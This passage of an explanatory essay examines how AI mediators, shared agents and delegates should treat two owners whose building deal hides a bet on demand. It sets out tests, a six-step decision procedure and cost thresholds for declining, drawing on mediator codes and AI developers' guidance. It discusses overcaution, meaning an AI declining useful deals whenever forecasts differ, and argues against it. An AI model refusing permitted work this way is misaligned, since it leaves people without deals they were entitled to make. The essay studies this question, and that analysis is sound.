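Ana and Ben together expect 104 from a building that will earn 50 whether demand is high or low. The draft still passes the common-forecast test. If *p* is the chance of high demand, Ana does better than by waiting when *p* is above 4/9, and Ben does when *p* is below 5/9, so both would gain from the deal under any shared forecast between those figures. But neither holds such a forecast. Under Ana's forecast, Ben would expect 0.2 × 70 − 0.8 × 20 = −2, which is 22 less than he gets from waiting, and Ana would expect the same under Ben's. The draft therefore fails the all-forecasts test. It passes the belief-neutral test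 because building earns 10 more than waiting in either state and the draft only determines who gets the money.

The draft combines a building project with a bet of 45 on demand, and these verdicts make more sense once the mediator separates the two. Suppose Ana and Ben build, but agree that whoever does well under the draft will pay the other 45. Each then ends up with 25 whatever the demand, which is 5 more than they would get by waiting, so this version passes every test.

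Neither of them will like the change at first, because each gives up an expected gain of 27. But each expects to win that 27 from the other (0.8 × 45 − 0.2 × 45 = 27), so they can't both be right. If they agreed about demand, the even split would still make sense to both, as Gilboa and colleagues ask of a trade, but the extra bet would not.

The mediator can also offer a smaller bet. With a stake of 5, the winner gets 30 and the loser gets 20, so nobody can end up worse off than by waiting, and each expects 28. With a stake of 8, the loser gets 17, but the deal still passes the all-forecasts test because each would expect slightly more than 20 even under the other's forecast. Stakes above about 8.3 fail the test, and the draft sets the stake at 45.

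Suppose building costs rise and the building earns only 30 in total. The draft gives 60 to whoever is right about demand and costs the other 30. Each still expects 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 30 = 42, so both still want to build. But Ana now needs *p* to be above 5/9 and Ben needs it to be below 4/9, so no shared forecast would make both want to build. Dividing the proceeds differently would not fix this, because building earns them only 30 in total and waiting earns them 40.

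Even a strong wish to bet on demand is no reason to build, because Ana and Ben could wait and bet 45 on demand anyway. The winner would end up with 65 and the loser with −25, so each would be 5 better off than under the draft, whoever was right. They would need a measure of demand that didn't depend on them building anything, such as local rents.

### From a shared "yes" to a decision

A mediator or other overseer could reach its decision in six steps.

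1. Write down what each party would get in each state, with and without the deal, and who else could lose. Compare the deal with the situation before negotiations began.
2. If the deal leaves nobody worse off in any state, act.
3. Otherwise, ask the parties separately for their forecasts, let them exchange evidence, and check whether they still agree.
4. Apply the all-forecasts test, or the common-forecast test if the deal is small and easily undone. If the deal passes, act.
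5. If the deal fails, look for a redesign that keeps the gain and depends less on who is right. Offer it openly, and present whatever it leaves out as a separate bet.
6. If the parties still want the bet, act after disclosure, provided that they understand it, can afford to lose, and are the only people who could. Otherwise, decline.

This order keeps refusal as a last resort. An overseer that started with the tests and stopped at the first failure would turn down Ana and Ben's building along with their bet.

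| Ana and Ben's situation | End |
|---|---|
| The building earns 50 and they split it evenly | Act |
| The building earns 50 and they want the draft terms | Redesign, then act after disclosure if both still want the bet |
| The building earns 30 and they can measure demand without it | Redesign: wait, and bet separately if they like |
| The building earns 30 and the loser would default on a loan from a neighbour | Decline |

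If the building earns 30 and they have no other way to measure demand, building it costs them 10 overall but settles their bet, as cutting open the pillow does. They can choose to spend their own money this way, so an overseer could still act after disclosure. The neighbour's loan changes the answer because the neighbour has not agreed to the bet.

Disclosure has to cover more than the fact that the parties disagree. Ana should know that the building earns 50 whatever the demand, that the draft adds a bet of 45, that Ben has taken the other side of that bet, and that if she is wrong, she will be 40 worse off than if she had waited. A mediator can explain nearly all of this from the contract alone, without revealing anyone's forecast.

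The AI can also show Ana and Ben that they disagree without asking either for a number. At even odds, the draft and the even split are worth the same to each of them, so anyone who prefers the draft must think their own side of the bet is more likely than not to win. If Ana and Ben choose between the two in front of each other and both pick the draft, each learns that the other expects the opposite outcome.

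A redesign needs the same openness. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, lists giving someone a watered-down version of a task without explaining why as a failure to avoid. An AI would be doing this if it replaced the draft with an even split without telling Ana and Ben. They might sign without noticing that their bet was gone, and whichever of them turned out to be right would have a fair complaint.

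### Weighing the two mistakes

An overseer will sometimes have to decide before it knows whether a deal is good. It can then compare the cost of acting on a bad deal with the cost of declining a good one. Let *b* be the chance that the deal is bad, *L* the loss from acting if it is bad, and *G* the gain missed by declining if it is good. Declining costs less on average when *b* × *L* is greater than (1 − *b*) × *G*, which is the same as:

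*b* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose Ana and Ben will split the proceeds evenly but don't yet have a firm price from the builder, so the building may earn either 50 or 30. Compared with waiting, they gain 10 in total if it earns 50 and lose 10 if it earns 30. The overseer should therefore decline if 30 is the more likely result.

Losses to outsiders lower that threshold. If a bad project would also cost the neighbours 80, *L* rises to 90 and the overseer should decline whenever the chance of a bad result is above 10%. The threshold rises if the decision can be reversed. For example, it would be 83% if Ana and Ben could abandon a bad project early and lose only 2. These figures give everyone's money equal weight, so an overseer who thinks some losses matter more would have to adjust them.

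Waste is a separate reason to decline, because it doesn't depend on who is right about demand. Once the overseer knows that the building will earn 30, *b* is 100%, whatever either party forecasts.

The parties may also not know that their reasons conflict. This is usually a reason to pause and tell them, since a short conversation can fix that. It is a reason to decline only if the overseer can't tell them, for example because the facts that would reveal the conflict are confidential and their owner won't release them.

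Pausing is often better than either acting or declining. If the building is equally likely to earn 50 or 30, building without knowing which gains nothing on average. With a firm price, Ana and Ben could build only if the building would earn 50, for an average gain of 0.5 × 10 = 5. Getting the price first is worthwhile if the quote and the delay together cost them less than 5.

### What declining too often costs

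An AI that declines whenever forecasts differ will block useful deals such as Agnes and Barry's start-up and the sale of the drug company. In the first version of Ana and Ben's case, refusing outright loses 10 every time. Anthropic writes of its own models that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'". It also wants Claude to avoid asking more clarifying questions than a simple task needs. Asking two people for forecasts before they swap a book for a magazine would be an example.

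Refusal may not prevent the bad deal either. Ana and Ben can sign the draft without the mediator or take it to a less careful one. They then lose the disclosure and the redesign, and may be worse off than if the mediator had stayed.

A strict test can also give a party a hidden veto. Suppose Ana and Ben both privately think demand is equally likely to be high or low. The draft is worth 25 to each of them and passes the all-forecasts test. Ben would prefer different terms, under which he gets a fixed 28 and Ana gets 22, so he tells the mediator that he is 60% sure demand will be low. By that forecast, Ana would expect 0.4 × 70 − 0.6 × 20 = 16 from the draft, less than she gets from waiting. The draft fails, and Ben can reopen the bargaining. He appears to have lost out, because the draft was worth 34 to him by his stated forecast.

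Ben could always have refused the draft openly, but then Ana would have known whom to blame. The veto is more serious in a group that decides by majority, where a single refusal isn't supposed to block a deal. Under the all-forecasts test, an outvoted member can make the deal fail by claiming to be certain of a state in which somebody loses.

A scoring rule could discourage this lie, and the common-forecast test would be unaffected by it, but the simplest defence is to treat a failed test as a reason to talk to the parties. With Ben's permission, the mediator can tell Ana that she would lose under his forecast, and she can reply that she disagrees with it and still wants the draft. Ben then has to accept the draft or refuse it himself. If he withholds permission, the mediator can still use the contract to explain the bet to Ana and ask whether she still wants the draft.

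### What a mediator can do

Human mediators already have rules about when to stay, speak up and leave. The American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution share a general code, the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005). Its central principle is self-determination, meaning that each party makes "free and informed choices as to process and outcome". According to the code, a mediator can't personally guarantee this but should, where appropriate, tell the parties how important it is to consult other professionals.

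Under this code, a mediator who can't be impartial must withdraw. If the parties are using the mediation to further a crime, or if someone's conduct undermines the process, the mediator should take steps that may include withdrawing. The code doesn't list an unwise deal among these grounds, so a mediator who followed it could help Ana and Ben sign the draft, provided their choice was informed.

Family mediators have more room to stop. Under the Association of Family and Conciliation Courts' *Model Standards for Family & Divorce Mediation*, a mediator's reasons for ending the process may include a party withholding information that the others need for an informed decision, or an agreement that the mediator reasonably believes to be "unconscionable or unsafe". A mediator who stops should try to limit the harm that stopping causes. The standards also recommend a cooling-off period before the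 parties sign. This would suit Ana and Ben well, since it is a small burden and gives each of them time to wonder why the other is so confident.

The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 518* (2025) addresses how far lawyers who mediate may go in criticising a deal. They should not tell a party that a settlement is in its best interest, because the party may mistake the mediator for its own lawyer. They may give truthful information that lets the parties judge for themselves, even if it makes the answer obvious. They may also predict how a court will rule, but shouldn't add that settling is therefore in a party's interest.

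An AI mediator could apply the same distinction to Ana and Ben. It can tell them that the building earns 50 whatever happens and that the draft adds a bet, and it can show them market data if they ask. It shouldn't tell Ana that the draft is good for her.

The opinion also sets a higher standard of honesty for mediators than for negotiators. Lawyers who bargain for a client have some freedom to exaggerate, because the other side expects it and discounts what they say. Parties have no reason to be on guard against a neutral, so lawyers who mediate must not lend credence to a statement they know is false. A mediator that privately encouraged both Ana and Ben would know that it was misleading at least one of them, even if it didn't know which.

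Two other rules matter for developers of AI mediators. Under the 2005 code, mediators must not convey what they hear in a private session "directly or indirectly" without permission. If the AI shaped a draft around Ben's secret, that could well count as conveying it indirectly. Under the same code, fees should not depend on the result, and AFCC adds that mediators should not advertise their settlement rates. A developer who rewarded a model for closing deals would give it an incentive that the profession tries to keep from human mediators.

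These rules were written for human mediators, so applying them to an AI requires some caution. AFCC's standards cover language models as tools for mediators. UMass Amherst (2026) reports new guidance on AI from its National Center for Technology and Dispute Resolution and an international partner, and that guidance is also meant for the judges, lawyers, mediators and arbitrators who use the technology.

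### What a shared agent has to settle in advance

A mediator that withdraws leaves Ana and Ben where they were. A shared agent that controls their land can't withdraw in the same sense, because doing nothing means waiting, which is one of the two options it has to choose between.

Lawyers who act for several clients at once are the nearest human parallel. Under the North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.7 Conflict of Interest*, a lawyer may not represent several parties to a negotiation if their interests are fundamentally antagonistic, but may if they are generally aligned. Ana and Ben fit both descriptions, because they share an interest in a building that earns 50 but have opposed interests in the bet. A lawyer could reasonably act for both on the building and tell them to get separate advice about the bet.

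The lawyer owes equal loyalty to both clients, and each is entitled to any information about the matter that might affect its interests. The lawyer should tell them this at the start and warn them that the lawyer will have to withdraw if one insists on keeping something material from the other. As a narrow exception, both clients can agree to leave certain secrets undisclosed, such as a trade secret that doesn't affect the joint work. If one client won't allow a disclosure that the other needs to make an informed decision, the lawyer can't properly ask the other to consent.

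That last rule would help a designer. If Ana tells the shared agent in confidence that a large tenant is about to arrive, the agent can't treat Ben's "yes" to the draft as informed consent. It should ask Ana for permission to tell Ben. If she refuses, it should leave the bet out of the draft. It can do so without telling Ben why if both of them accepted such a rule at the outset.

Lawyers' rules also cast doubt on consent given long in advance. A client can consent to future conflicts of interest, but the North Carolina State Bar regards open-ended consent as ordinarily ineffective, because the client is unlikely to have understood the risks. Clients can also revoke their consent later. The policy that Critch and Russell describe, in which an agent keeps shifting weight towards the party who forecasts better, requires this kind of open-ended consent. Parties who approve it on the first day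 can't foresee every bet it will settle. A designer could require fresh approval once a party's weight has fallen by an agreed amount, although this would give up part of the policy's gain.

Critch and Russell assume in a footnote that the agent can't mediate the remaining disagreement. A shared agent should therefore try to mediate first, by showing Ana and Ben each other's evidence, and act as the final judge only if they still disagree.

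When the agent does act, it can decide whether to build by adding up the two owners' money with equal weights. The totals are the same in both states, so it doesn't need a forecast. It builds when the total is 50 and waits when the total is 30, even though both owners ask the agent to build in each case. But the total doesn't determine how to divide the 50, because the draft and the even split add up to the same amount. If the designer lets the owners' preferences break the tie, the agent will choose the draft and place the bet. A rule against bets that the owners haven't separately approved would prevent this.

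AI developers' published rules mostly concern whose instructions prevail when they conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) ranks the company's own rules first, then instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, then those from the user. Between instructions of equal rank, a later one replaces an earlier one. This works well when one person changes her mind, but if Ana and Ben both write to the same assistant as users, it favours whoever writes last. If both write "build", the rule doesn't apply because their instructions don't conflict.

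Anthropic also ranks the parties whose instructions Claude should follow, which it calls principals. It generally trusts itself most, then operators (the businesses that deploy Claude), then users, though the order isn't strict. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests. Under either company's rules, the business that deploys a shared agent can therefore give it an instruction about bets, and that instruction would normally outrank a joint request from Ana and Ben.

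Both companies also limit how far a model should substitute its own judgement for the user's. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives, and to voice concerns about a request while still respecting their wishes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. These statements support acting after disclosure when Ana and Ben are risking only their own money.

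They give less support when a mistake would be permanent. OpenAI asks for extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if asked. It also wants Claude to be open about declining, although Claude need not always give its reasons. A shared agent that decides to wait should at least tell Ana and Ben that it isn't building, so they can ask somebody else.

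### What a delegate owes to each side

A delegate owes loyalty to only one party, but it has more trouble deciding what honesty requires. Suppose Ana's delegate learns from public planning records that a large employer is moving in next door, and concludes that demand is 95% likely to be high. Ben hasn't seen the records. On the draft terms, Ana can now expect 0.95 × 70 − 0.05 × 20 = 65.5, and Ben 0.05 × 70 − 0.95 × 20 = −15.5.

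A mediator that found the same records could show them to both owners. Ana's delegate has no general duty to correct Ben's forecast, because it works for Ana. Anthropic says that when Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. By this standard, the delegate may keep quiet about the records, but it may not tell Ben that demand looks weak. If Ben asks what it knows, it can decline to answer.

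The delegate should also tell Ana where her gain comes from. Compared with waiting, she expects to gain 45.5 from the draft and Ben can expect to lose 35.5, so only 10 of her gain comes from the building and the rest comes from Ben. Ana may be happy to take Ben's money, or she may not want to take it from someone she will own land with for years. A loyal delegate shouldn't assume either, and a short interview about prices and bargaining style wouldn't reveal which is true. The delegate should also tell her that Ben may be eager because he knows something too.

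Ben's own delegate should protect him in the same way, by asking why Ana is so keen before it accepts. When each side has a delegate and there is no mediator, this question may be the only safeguard either of them has.

Recent experiments reveal little about whether delegates would ask it, because neither the chip-trading games nor Anthropic's office markets tested how delegates handle conflicting forecasts. A useful next study would give two delegates' users opposite forecasts and count how often either delegate noticed that its user was betting against the other user.

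Even delegates that recognised the bet might fail to agree on a replacement. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied agents whose developers train them separately and give them different ideas of fairness. In one of their games, two players get nothing unless they choose the same option. One option pays 4 to the first player and 1 to the second, and the other pays 2 to each. An agent that maximises the total will insist on the first option and one that protects whoever does worst will insist on the second, so both can end up with nothing even though each follows a reasonable principle.

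Learning methods that normally produce cooperation failed in games of this kind when the agents followed incompatible principles. Stastny and colleagues built agents that could switch between principles, and these cooperated significantly more often. But an agent flexible enough to cooperate with many partners is also easier to exploit, which limited the improvement.

Ana's and Ben's delegates could face the same difficulty once they take the bet out of the draft. They would still have to divide the 50, and each could find a principle that favoured its own user. They would have a better chance of agreeing on a split if they chose a rule for dividing the proceeds before either looked at the market.
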